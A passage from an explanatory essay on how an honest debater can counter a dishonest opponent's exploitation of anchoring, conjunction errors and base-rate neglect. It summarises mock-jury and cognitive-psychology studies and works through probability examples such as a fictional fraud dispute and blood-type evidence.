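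Debate organizers also cannot measure each judge's pull toward an anchor in advance and subtract it. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Röseler (2025) found no conditions that yet allow reliable measurement of a person's susceptibility to anchoring, and raises the possibility that stable differences between people do not exist. The w in the linear model can describe a group's average pull, but an individual judge cannot use it to determine how much to correct.

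### Attacking a number in court

Lawyers face a live version of the honest debater's problem when the other side asks a jury for an enormous sum. In 2016 a team of researchers reported a mock-trial experiment on this in the *Iowa Law Review*. Mock jurors saw a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff demanded either $250,000 or $5 million for harms such as pain and suffering. The defense replied in one of three ways:

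- It ignored the demand.
- It attacked the demand as outrageous, and argued that this made the plaintiff's whole case less credible.
- It offered a counter-anchor, saying that if the jurors awarded anything, it should be only $50,000.

Each juror decided whether the defendant was liable and how much to award. The researchers then combined these decisions in a computer simulation to produce jury verdicts.

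The $5 million demand made jurors slightly less likely to find the defendant liable, so asking for too much had a cost. But it raised the awards by far more than enough to make up for this. What matters to the plaintiff is the product:

expected award = probability of a finding of liability × average award if liable

In a hypothetical lawsuit, a large damages demand lowers the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 45% but raises the average award after a win from $200,000 to $1 million. The expected award therefore rises from $100,000 to $450,000. Similarly, a dishonest debater who states an extreme probability may lose some credibility but still gain overall.

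None of the three replies effectively countered the $5 million demand. The choice of reply mattered more when the demand was $250,000. According to a summary of the experiment by CLM, a publisher for the insurance-claims industry, the counter-anchor lowered awards the most but did not fully cancel the effect of the plaintiff's figure. It also did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, although defense lawyers often fear that naming any sum will sound like an admission.

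Magnus, in *Combatting Jury Anchoring*, a guide for defense lawyers, reports that awards after the counter-anchor were 43% lower than when the defense ignored the demand, and 76% lower than when it attacked the demand. Magnus does not say which demand these figures refer to. If both refer to the same one, jurors awarded more than twice as much when the defense attacked it as when the defense ignored it. An attack keeps jurors' attention on the number, and such attention made anchoring stronger in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, but the mock trial was not designed to test that explanation.

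None of the three defenses named the bias, so the failed attack does not show that naming it fails. A lawyer who calls $5 million outrageous is saying that the figure is unreasonable and that the person who asked for it is greedy. A juror can agree with both points without learning that the figure has already affected the sum they have in mind. To name the bias, the lawyer would have to say something like, "Even if you think $5 million is absurd, having heard it will make you award more." The nearest evidence about explaining an anchor, rather than attacking it, still comes from Wilson and colleagues and the later replications.

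Jurors also have better reason than Wilson's students to take the number seriously, because a lawyer's demand might reflect knowledge of the case or of what other juries have awarded. The students' identification numbers had nothing to do with physicians. Pain has no correct monetary value, so the experiment shows how far each reply moved the awards, but not whether it made them more accurate.

### Later evidence on counter-anchors

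Other tests of counter-anchors have had mixed results. Magnus cites one from 2002 in which a counter-anchor reduced awards and another from 2006 in which it had no effect. The State Bar of Montana's *Jury Economics* describes a 2020 study by Sound Jury Consulting with thousands of mock jurors, in which a defense figure of $2 million lowered the average award by $10 million. However, the firm is paid to advise trial lawyers and was testing a technique it recommends.

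*Requesting Less, Winning More* (Shaw and Larson, 2026) describes some plaintiffs' lawyers who leave modest economic losses out of their claims because they believe a small figure would reduce the much larger award they want for pain and suffering. These experienced advocates could be wrong, but their belief fits the broader research on anchoring in law, which was extensive enough by 2021 for Bystranowski and colleagues to publish a meta-analysis.

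### Why a counter-anchor does not track the truth

Suppose that counter-anchors do work. They could then reduce the damage from an exploit without making the judge any better at finding the right answer. Adding a second number to the linear model shows why. Let C be the counter-anchor and give each number its own pull:

J = (1 − w₁ − w₂)E + w₁A + w₂C

As before, E is the judge's unaided estimate, A is the anchor and J is the estimate the judge actually gives. Take E = 30%, A = 80% and a pull of 0.3 for each number. Without a counter-anchor, the judge's estimate is 45%. If the honest debater replies with the lowest possible number, 0%, it becomes

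J = 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 0% = 36%

The estimate is still 6 points too high. To bring the judge back to exactly 30%, the two pulls have to cancel, which requires

C = E − (w₁ / w₂)(A − E)

If both anchors pull equally, the counter-anchor would have to be 30% − 50% = −20%, but a probability cannot be below zero. A counter-anchor in dollars has the same limit, since a defense lawyer cannot propose a negative award.

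The model may overestimate the total pull, because Wilson and colleagues suggest that two competing numbers in memory dilute each other's effects. If the two numbers instead split a total pull of 0.3 equally, a counter-anchor of 0% would leave the estimate at 33%, which is still too high. Canceling the anchor would still require a counter-anchor of −20%.

Suppose the judge's unaided estimate is 60% and is correct in both cases. The judge should then answer "probably not" in the first case and "probably" in the second.

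| Numbers the judge hears | Estimate when E = 30% | Estimate when E = 60% | Gap between the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| 80% | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| 80% and 0% | 36% | 48% | 12 points |
| 80% and 40% | 48% | 60% | 12 points |

In the second case, the judge would have answered correctly at 66%, but the counter-anchor of 0% lowers the estimate to 48%, on the wrong side of the line. A counter-anchor of 40% happens to restore the estimate to exactly 60%, but it makes the first case worse, raising 45% to 48%. To choose the right counter-anchor, the honest debater would have to know the judge's unaided estimate and how strongly each anchor pulls it. Being right gives a debater no advantage under the formula, because each extra point on the counter-anchor adds 0.3 points to the estimate whatever the truth is.

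The last column shows that hearing 80% alone shrinks the gap between the two cases from 30 points to 21, and adding the counter-anchor shrinks it to 12, because the judge's own reading of the evidence then counts for 40% of the answer instead of 70%. Even when a counter-anchor brings an estimate closer to the truth, it can leave the judge less able to tell a weak case from a strong one. If the two numbers only share the original pull, the gap stays at 21 points, so the size of this effect depends on how much each number weakens the other's pull.

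The 14% in the Tarrow dispute would work the same way if the honest debater stated it without the calculation. In the first case, with pulls of 0.3 each, it would bring the estimate to about 40%. But a judge who follows the calculation can count 16 cheating companies among the 114 that the program flags, and answer 14% without starting from 90% or any other number in the debate.

Wilson and colleagues found some evidence that knowing about a subject protects people from anchoring. In their first experiment, 116 students either drew the number 1,930 from a bag or drew no number, then estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The anchor raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the subject. It did not affect those who said they knew more, whose estimates were fairly close to the correct figure of 159. The experiment did not control how much each student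 knew, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The students had also learned about the United Nations before the experiment, whereas a debate judge has to learn the relevant facts from the debaters.

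## Exposing a conjunction error

Unlike anchoring, a conjunction error breaks a rule that an honest debater can show the judge. The proof takes one sentence: whenever "A and B" is true, A is true as well. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people accept this proof when they read it beside an argument for the wrong answer. The tests resemble a debate in which each side makes one argument and neither replies.

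### Linda and the die

One test used Linda, the outspoken philosophy graduate whom most people think is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. At the University of British Columbia, 58 students read her description and two arguments, then chose the argument they found more convincing. The valid argument was that some female bank tellers are not feminists, and Linda might be one of them. The invalid argument was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, so she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. Most students (65%) chose the invalid argument.

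The other test concerned a die with four green faces and two red ones. Someone rolls it 20 times, and a player who has bet on a particular sequence wins $25 if it appears on successive rolls. With G for green and R for red, the two sequences that matter are RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer one is just the shorter one with a G in front, so it cannot appear unless the shorter one does. Starting from any given roll, the chances are

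P(RGRRR) = (1/3)⁴ × 2/3 ≈ 0.8%

P(GRGRRR) = 2/3 × P(RGRRR) ≈ 0.5%

But the die is mostly green, and the longer sequence has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like what the die would produce. Tversky and Kahneman offered 260 students these two sequences and a third that almost nobody chose. Among students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those imagining the bet.

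They then showed 88 other students, at Stanford, two arguments about the same pair and asked which, if either, was correct. The valid argument was that the longer sequence contains the shorter, so a bet on the shorter can win when a bet on the longer loses, but not the reverse. The invalid argument was that the mix of colors in the longer sequence is closer to the mix on the die. This time 76% chose the valid argument.

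### Why the argument about the die did better

Tversky and Kahneman credit the combination of a chance process and a bet with exposing the error. A bettor has to think about when each option pays, which draws attention to the cases in which one wins and the other loses. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, an honest debater could help the judge by turning a dispute about probability into an imaginary bet.

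Their other results support this only in part. When they asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", compared with the 85% who had called it more probable. The die problem also involved a chance process and a bet, and more than 60% of students got it wrong before anyone gave them an argument. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* reports that in a repeated gamble, 61% of 157 people chose the conjunction on the first roll and 29% did after 30 rolls. A wager may make the valid argument easier to accept, but people often need either the argument or some practice as well.

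The two tests also differed in other ways. The Linda students said which argument was more convincing, while the Stanford students said which was correct, and a person can find an argument appealing while suspecting that it is wrong. The valid argument about the die spelled out who wins and who loses, but the one about Linda left readers to work out why it mattered that some bank tellers are not feminists. The students also came from different universities, though this probably matters less, since students at both did about equally badly on the bet. Nobody varied these features one at a time, and neither test recorded whether students changed their answers after reading the arguments.

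An honest debater can still do everything the more successful version did. In the Tarrow dispute, the debater might say, "Suppose you could bet on fraud, or on fraud by a finance director who needed the loan. The first bet wins whenever the second does. It also wins if someone else committed the fraud, or if the director did it for a bonus."

### Accepting the rule without applying it

Tversky and Kahneman tried several other ways of getting people to notice the rule in Linda's case.

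| Version of the question | Who answered | Share who still erred |
|---|---|---|
| Which statement is more probable? | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Which would you bet on? | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

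The "whether or not" wording also made the statement seem more likely. When separate groups rated the likelihood of each statement, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" 3.9, and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" 4.5. The first two mean the same thing, but feminism suits Linda, and mentioning it raised the rating. An honest debater who tells the judge to consider fraud "whether or not the finance director was desperate" may likewise make fraud itself seem more likely.

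Statistical training helped the graduate students, who saw an easy comparison, but it made almost no difference when the two statements appeared among six others in a list to be ranked. In that test, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error about Linda, compared with 89% of students with no training. Professional forecasters also made the error when each group judged only one statement. At a 1982 congress, one group gave a typical estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave a typical estimate of 0.47% for the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. A judge who has heard only the detailed accusation is in the second group's position, and even a judge who knows the rule may need a debater to present the shorter claim for comparison.

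People can concede a conjunction error quickly once someone points it out. Tversky and Kahneman found that practicing physicians broke the conjunction rule in 91% of direct comparisons when ranking a patient's likely symptoms. They then confronted another 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, with their errors on the same questionnaire. A few mentioned "the nature of clinical experience", but they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. This is encouraging for an honest debater, although the researchers did not report whether the physicians did better afterwards, and no opponent was there to offer them an excuse.

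The students were harder to persuade. In interviews, most of those without training had noticed that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, and they generally accepted the rule in the abstract but did not see that it settled the question. One student who had just agreed that the rule was valid said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." With a judge like this, the debater has to state the rule and also explain that it holds however well the description fits.

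Some people may be receptive to having the error pointed out because they already doubt their answer. In *Biased but in Doubt*, only 24% of answers to conjunction problems were correct, but people were about 10% less confident in their answers than on similar problems where the appealing answer was also correct. The difference remained when only wrong answers were counted.

Replacing percentages with counts helped more than any of the changes to the Linda question. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. The error rate was 25% when students estimated how many men out of 100 instead, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Counting individual men seems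 to make it clear that one group is part of the other. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) notes that the original finding came from a question about health and age. Heart attacks and ages are easier to count than the possible lives of one woman, as in the Linda question, or the possible frauds at one company.

### Arguments on both sides

To test whether psychologists are right to call such answers errors, Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, gave people arguments for and against the standard answers to several problems and measured who switched. The test relies on the understanding/acceptance principle, which Slovic and Tversky proposed in 1974 and which holds that the better people understand a correct rule, the more readily they accept it. Hitchcock's (2000) review of Stanovich's book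 *Who Is Rational?* explains that, if so, people who hear arguments for two competing rules should tend to move toward the correct one, which is much the same hope that debate depends on.

People do not always move toward the standard answer. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against a principle of rational choice, which says that an outcome should not affect a decision if it would be the same whichever option they chose. People found the argument against the principle at least as compelling as the argument for it, and they did not tend to change their choices to fit the principle. Stanovich and West likewise found no strong movement toward the standard answer on two base-rate problems.

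Under the understanding/acceptance principle, such failures suggest that the rule may not suit the problem, but they could also mean that a bad argument beat a good one. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objects that there is little evidence that anyone can apply the principle successfully. A dishonest debater tries to make people understand an argument for the truth and still reject it, so researchers need questions with known answers to tell which debater was right, and cannot rely on the direction in which a judge moves.

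On the Linda problem, the evidence that fits the principle concerns ability. The same two psychologists had earlier given the problem to 150 students. The 121 who made the error had scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admission test, than the 29 who avoided it. That supports the standard answer, but these students had worked on the problem alone, so their scores do not show whose mind a debater's argument would change.

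### A short lesson in the rule

More recent experiments have taught people the rule and then tested them on new problems. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from earlier work by Boissin, De Neys and colleagues for 147 French speakers. The participants worked on conjunction problems, base-rate problems and an arithmetic puzzle. In a typical conjunction problem, they read that Kadin is 32, has studied astronomy and likes science fiction, then judged whether he is more likely to be a longshoreman or both a longshoreman and a stargazer.

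All participants tried three practice examples of each type of problem. After each example, 70 of them read a short explanation of the right answer and the common wrong answer. The other 77 got no explanation. The results below are for later problems in which the appealing answer was wrong, averaged over the three types.

| Group | Correct before practice | Correct after practice |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 51.5% | 84.2% |
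| Without explanations | 42.8% | 44.2% |

The researchers also asked for a quick first answer, within five seconds for conjunction problems, while participants held a pattern of dots in memory. Accuracy on these answers rose from 37.8% to 82.8% with explanations, so most people no longer needed to stop and correct themselves. They still got about nine in ten correct on problems where the appealing answer was right, so they had not simply learned to distrust appealing answers. Unlike the warnings about persuasion, the explanations made people better at distinguishing problems where the appealing answer was right from those where it was wrong.

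The explanations named the common mistake and showed how to find the right answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Franiatte and colleagues also avoided telling participants how they had personally done, so that they would not feel judged. A debater who says "you have just made a conjunction error" gives that kind of personal feedback. Even under these gentler conditions, 15.8% of the trained group mostly kept giving the biased answer. *Boosting debiasing* tests repeated sessions because some people still give biased answers after one. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* describes the wider evidence on training as contradictory, though some benefits have lasted for months.

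The people who scored high after the training also had no opponent trying to mislead them. The Linda students read an argument for the wrong answer beside the valid one, and only 35% preferred the valid one. Choosing between arguments is a different task from solving a new problem, so comparing the two experiments does not show how much an opponent lowers accuracy.

### A different reading of the question

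Some psychologists doubt that most of these people made an error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, so an answer can violate probability theory without being irrational. A juror who calls a story probable may mean that it is coherent. Others point out that when "Linda is a bank teller" appears next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", a reader may take the shorter statement to mean that she is not a feminist, in which case choosing the longer one doesn't violate probability theory. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, suggest that such ambiguity may also explain why people seem to hold two contradictory beliefs about Linda at once.

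Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated much of this. People who rated each statement separately had no reason to read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", yet 82% still erred. The "whether or not" wording rules out that reading, and 57% still erred. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood a symptom on the list, and 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. The die problem does not mention probability, and neither of its two bets joins events with "and", yet most people got it wrong even with money at stake.

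Misreading may well account for part of the Linda result, since the error became less common as the wording became clearer, but it does not explain the die result. The success of the French lesson fits both views, because an explanation can correct a person's reasoning or tell them what the question means. An honest debater benefits either way, but a judge who understood "fraud" as "fraud for some other reason" has made no mistake and may resent being accused of one. Asking about "fraud by anyone, for any reason" removes the ambiguity without accusing the judge.

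### Four likely steps

In the Linda problem, people compare two statements. A story in a debate usually has more parts, and each may be quite likely. Suppose the dishonest debater in the Tarrow dispute gives a four-step account and puts the chance of each step at 80%, given that the earlier ones happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| On its true figures, Tarrow could not renew the loan | 80% | 80% |
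| The finance director learned this before March | 80% | 64% |
| The accounts staff were willing to alter the books | 80% | 51% |
| The director had them book April's sales early | 80% | 41% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41. A judge who has heard "80%" four times may come away thinking that the whole story is about 80% likely. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people sometimes average probabilities in this way when they receive them as numbers. The honest debater can present the multiplication as a count:

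"Accept all four of my opponent's figures, and picture 100 companies like Tarrow. In 80 of them the loan is in trouble. In 64 the director also knows it. In 51 the staff would also go along, and in 41 the director goes through with it. In the other 59, this story is false."

This rebuttal disputes none of the steps, so the opponent cannot answer it by defending them one at a time. It also needs no claim about what is going on in the judge's mind. But 41% is only the chance of this particular fraud, and the question was whether Tarrow falsified its accounts in any way:

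P(fraud) = P(this story) + P(fraud in some other way)

If there is a 15% chance that Tarrow committed fraud in some other way, the total probability of fraud is 56% and the dishonest debater wins. The multiplication shows that the story is less likely than it sounds, but not that Tarrow is probably innocent.

The conjunction rule is more useful here when combined with the earlier calculation from the base rate and the screening program, which put the chance of fraud at 14%. The story cannot be more likely than fraud, so if 14% is right, the story is at most 14% likely, and the opponent's four figures cannot all be right. If the four steps were equally likely, each could be at most about 61% likely, because 0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14. The opponent must then lower at least one figure or argue that 14% is too low, perhaps because it leaves out the loan.

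The honest debater also has to multiply the right numbers. The calculation works because each 80% assumes that the earlier steps happened. If the debaters have said only that each step is 80% likely on its own, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how closely the steps are connected. Suppose that once Tarrow's loan is in trouble, each later step is 95% likely given the ones before it. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 69%. A debater who multiplied four 0.8s would tell the judge 41%, and could persuade a judge who correctly thought the story was probably true that it was probably false.

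## Exposing base-rate neglect

Correcting a conjunction error takes no data, but correcting base-rate neglect takes three figures and a calculation that few people manage unaided. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a patient probably has a disease. Of the people tested for it, 1% have it. The test is positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't, and this patient tested positive. The dishonest debater tells the judge that the test catches nine cases in ten and rarely gives a false alarm. Both statements are true, but a judge who hears nothing else may put the chance of disease at 90% or more, when it is about 15%.

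### One reply in three forms

| Form | What the honest debater says |
|---|---|
| Label | "My opponent is neglecting the base rate." |
| Bayes' rule | "The chance is (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 15%." |
| Counts | "Picture 10,000 people who take the test. 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 don't have it, but 495 of them test positive too. So 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the disease, about 15%." |

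As in the Tarrow dispute, the label gives the judge no figure. The formula and the counts contain the same information, but with the counts the judge has only one division to check:

P(disease | positive test) = sick people who test positive / everyone who tests positive = 90 / 585 ≈ 15%

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. The sick and the healthy appear in their true proportions, so the 90 and the 495 already include the base rate. A debater could still use whole numbers that leave it out, by saying that 90 of every 100 sick people and 5 of every 100 healthy people test positive. Both groups are then counted per 100 people, as if they were equally large, and a judge who divides 90 by 95 will get about 95%.

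### How much counting helps

People tend to give the accuracy of the evidence as their answer to such problems. *Are Juries Competent to Evaluate Statistical Evidence?* (Thompson, 1989) describes a problem from Tversky and Kahneman in which 15% of a city's cabs are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The typical answer is that the cab was 80% likely to be blue, but Bayes' rule gives 41%.

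People solve such problems much more often when given counts, known as natural frequencies, instead of probabilities. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people succeeded with probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reported a benefit in 1995, and the table below takes their figures from *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. It also includes results for medical students, from *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and for managers, from *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. The last two rows, from *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, compare plain text with a tree diagram, which divides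 the whole group into sick and healthy people, then divides each of those groups by test result.

| Test | Correct from probabilities | Correct from counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995 | 22% | 48% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree diagram only | 22% | 60% |

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds evolved to handle counts of events, not percentages. Others think counts help because they show which groups are subsets of others. The tree diagrams fit the second view, since they raised accuracy even when labeled with probabilities. But using counts on the tree raised accuracy by a further 38 points, so an honest debater who can show the judge a diagram should put counts on it.

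Even with counts, most people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many people turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. This suggests that an honest debater should carry the calculation through to "90 of 585" instead of stopping at the counts.

These people all had to find the answer themselves. A debate judge only has to follow someone else's calculation, which is easier, so the 24% probably underestimates how many judges would accept a correct one. But nobody was offering the participants a wrong calculation. Research on criminal trials comes closer to that situation.

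### Two fallacies about a match

A forensic expert often tells a jury that the defendant matches the criminal in some way, such as blood type, and that a certain percentage of people would match. That percentage is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an innocent person would match, not the base rate of guilt. The probability of guilt based on all the other evidence serves as the base rate.

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named two mistakes that people make with this figure. One, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to subtract it from 100% and treat the result as the probability of guilt. One of the researchers had met an experienced prosecutor who reasoned that if 10% of people share the blood type, there is a 90% chance that the defendant is guilty. By the same reasoning, if every lawyer owns a briefcase and only one person in ten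 owns one, anyone with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer.

The 90% can be wrong in either direction, depending on the other evidence.

| Chance of guilt before the match | Prosecutor's fallacy | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 90% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |

So naming this fallacy, like naming base-rate neglect, doesn't tell the judge which way to correct.

The defense attorney's fallacy is to treat the match as worthless because many other people would match too. If 1% of people have the blood type, a city of a million has about 10,000 such people, and the defendant is only one of them. But the police have reason to suspect very few of the others. Because only 1% of innocent people would match, the match multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, whatever the size of the city. Either side can use either argument, and *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony*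 (2025) notes that defense lawyers have used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence.

### Half a count

In Thompson and Schumann's first experiment, 144 students read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. The police caught a suspect nearby who matched the clerk's description, and found the mask and the money in a trash can. On average, the students put the chance that the suspect was guilty at 25%. They then read that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of this if he was innocent. The others read that 2% of people have such hair, about 20,000 in a city of a million.

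The researchers classified students who answered exactly 98% as committing the prosecutor's fallacy, and students who did not change their first estimate as committing the defense attorney's fallacy.

| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 22.2% | 4.2% |
| Defense attorney's fallacy | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Average final estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

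The second wording nearly eliminated the prosecutor's fallacy, but it also left students' average estimate further from the right answer. Applying Bayes' rule to each student's own first estimate gives an average of 93%. This change in the average estimate is more reliable than the rise in the defense attorney's fallacy, which doubled, but only from 6 students to 12, a statistically marginal increase.

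The 20,000 is only half of a natural frequency. It gives the students the number of people in the city who would match, but not the number of people under similar suspicion who would be guilty. Students who consider only the first number can easily think that many people could have done it. An honest debater who answers "98%" by pointing to the 20,000 would be telling the truth but misleading the judge in the opposite direction.

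### Two wrong arguments

The second experiment added arguments. Its 73 students read about a murder in which the victim had wounded the killer with a knife. The killer's blood at the scene was of a type that one person in 100 has. A detective noticed that one of the victim's neighbors was wearing a bandage, and estimated a 10% chance that the neighbor was guilty. The detective then learned that the neighbor had the killer's blood type, and the students had to say whether the estimate should change, and to what.

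Each student read two arguments and answered after each one. Half read the prosecution's argument first, and half read the defense's first. The prosecution argued that only 1% of people have this blood type, so there is a 1% chance that someone else did it and a 99% chance that the neighbor did. The defense argued that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have the blood type, so the evidence only makes the neighbor one of 2,000 possible killers and has little relevance.

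Both arguments are wrong, and the correct answer is 92%. A complete count explains why:

"Picture 1,000 suspects with as much evidence against them as this man had before the blood test. 100 of them are guilty, and all 100 match. Of the 900 who are innocent, 9 match. So 100 of the 109 who match are guilty."

The students did not see this argument. The defense's argument convinced 50 of them (68.5%) and the prosecution's convinced 21 (28.8%). Fourteen of these students accepted both arguments, although one implied that the match was almost conclusive and the other that it was almost worthless. Only 16 students (22%) rejected both.

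| Order of arguments | Average estimate after the first | Average estimate after both |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, then defense | 42% | 29% |
| Defense, then prosecution | 18% | 20% |

Thompson and Schumann attribute the difference between the two orders to anchoring on the first answer. The average across all answers was 28%. If the opposing errors had simply averaged out, the students would have ended near 55%, halfway between 99% and 10%, and even that would have been far too low.

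Doubts about the laboratory can hardly explain the gap between 28% and 92%. The 92% figure depends on the laboratory having made no mistakes, which a sensible student might doubt. But for 28% to be right, an innocent man would need about a 29% chance of matching, instead of 1%.

Of the 37 students who had read only the prosecution's argument, just 3 answered 99%, while 18 said that the detective should stay at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students noticed something "fishy" about the argument and disregarded the blood evidence too. If so, they overcorrected without any opponent prompting them. An honest debater who discredits the opponent's 99% therefore also has to explain how much weight the match deserves, or the judge may disregard it.

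The experiment did not test an honest rebuttal, because neither argument was correct. It also had no group that answered without reading an argument, so it can't show how much either argument changed the students' answers. Thompson and Schumann add that the results may depend on the wording. But the experiment shows that hearing two opposing errors need not lead people to the truth between them, and it suggests that a bad argument for one error can promote the other.

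In a debate about whether the neighbor was probably the killer, the correct answer would be yes. An honest debater who carelessly argued that the probability was 99% would be on the right side, but a dishonest opponent could win by truthfully pointing out the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Fighting fallacy with fallacy

Thompson and Schumann noted that a lawyer worried about the prosecutor's fallacy "might do well to fight fallacy with fallacy", though this would make jurors undervalue the evidence. They later tested this with a four-hour videotaped trial based on a real murder case, an experiment Thompson describes in the 1989 article. The 116 mock jurors heard that the defendant's blood matched blood at the scene on markers found in 2% of people. Depending on the version, the closing arguments included the prosecutor's fallacy, the defense attorney's fallacy, both or neither. Each fallacy took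 less than a minute. A fifth version left out the blood match.

Before deliberating, half the jurors voted to convict, with no significant differences between the versions. After deliberating in groups of six, 70% of those who had heard the prosecutor's fallacy without a reply voted to convict, and their average estimate of guilt was 85%. In the other versions, 17% to 30% voted to convict, and the average estimates were 51% to 59%.

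The defense's fallacy neutralized the prosecution's, since jurors who heard both ended up much like jurors who heard neither. But both groups gave the blood match too little weight. Starting from the estimates of jurors who never heard about the match, Bayes' rule gives a chance of guilt above 90%. The jurors who came closest to that figure had heard only the prosecutor's fallacy, and Thompson asks what the legal system should do if only a trick can get jurors to give such evidence its proper weight. The results are tentative because jurors who deliberate together influence one another, and 116 jurors in groups of six make only about four juries per version.

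Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, used a larger and more representative group, 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware. The participants watched a 70-minute film of a robbery trial that turned on DNA from two hairs. The prosecution's expert said the test excluded 99.98% of white people, which left about six white men in the area. The defense's expert put the number at 57. The prosecutor avoided the prosecutor's fallacy, but the defense lawyer argued that the match proved nothing because so many other men could have left the hairs.

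About 40% of the jurors agreed that the match was completely irrelevant for this reason, and deliberation hardly changed that figure. Some might have thought so without hearing the lawyer's argument, but every juror heard it, so there was no comparison group. Kaye and colleagues estimate very roughly that 16% committed the prosecutor's fallacy, although nobody in the film had suggested it.

One juror answered the defense well during deliberation. There might be 57 men with matching DNA, the juror said, but not 57 who were also six feet tall, weighed 170 pounds and had a scar on their face, and "with that DNA match it really narrows it down". The juror applied the idea behind Bayes' rule without using the formula or naming a fallacy, and gave the other jurors a way to use the number, by asking how many of the 57 men also fit the rest of the evidence.

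### Explaining what the evidence is worth

A few experiments have given jurors a correct explanation. In *Jurors' Use of Probabilistic Evidence* (1996), Smith, Penrod and colleagues exposed some mock jurors, mostly students, to either the prosecutor's fallacy or the defense attorney's fallacy, and taught some of them how to apply Bayes' rule to the blood evidence. According to Kaye and colleagues, the lesson made no difference on average but helped jurors overcome the defense attorney's fallacy. The prosecutor's fallacy had little effect on jurors to begin with, so the lesson had less to correct.

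Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, got a more encouraging result from members of an Illinois jury pool. They varied how the trial presented and explained the chance of a coincidental match. Some versions reduced the tendency to undervalue the match without encouraging the fallacies that exaggerate it. This suggests that correcting one error does not have to promote the other if the correction explains how much the evidence should count.

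These results are evidence that explaining the fallacy helps, but not that naming it adds anything. Kilberger (2023), in *Something Doesn’t Add Up*, proposes that courts give juries standard instructions to deal with fallacies about DNA statistics. These instructions would come from the court rather than a debater, but the article doesn't test them.

The fallacies seem to matter for verdicts. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 people online a case with either a DNA match or a matching shoeprint. Many accepted fallacious statements about the expert's testimony, and they weighed the evidence and voted differently from those who did not. This correlation can't show that correcting the fallacy would have changed anyone's vote.

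Thompson and Newman also found that, on average, jurors gave a DNA match about the right weight but a shoeprint match too little. They calculated the right weight for each participant from that person's own estimates of how likely a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was. The same explanation may therefore be a useful correction for one kind of evidence and unnecessary for another.

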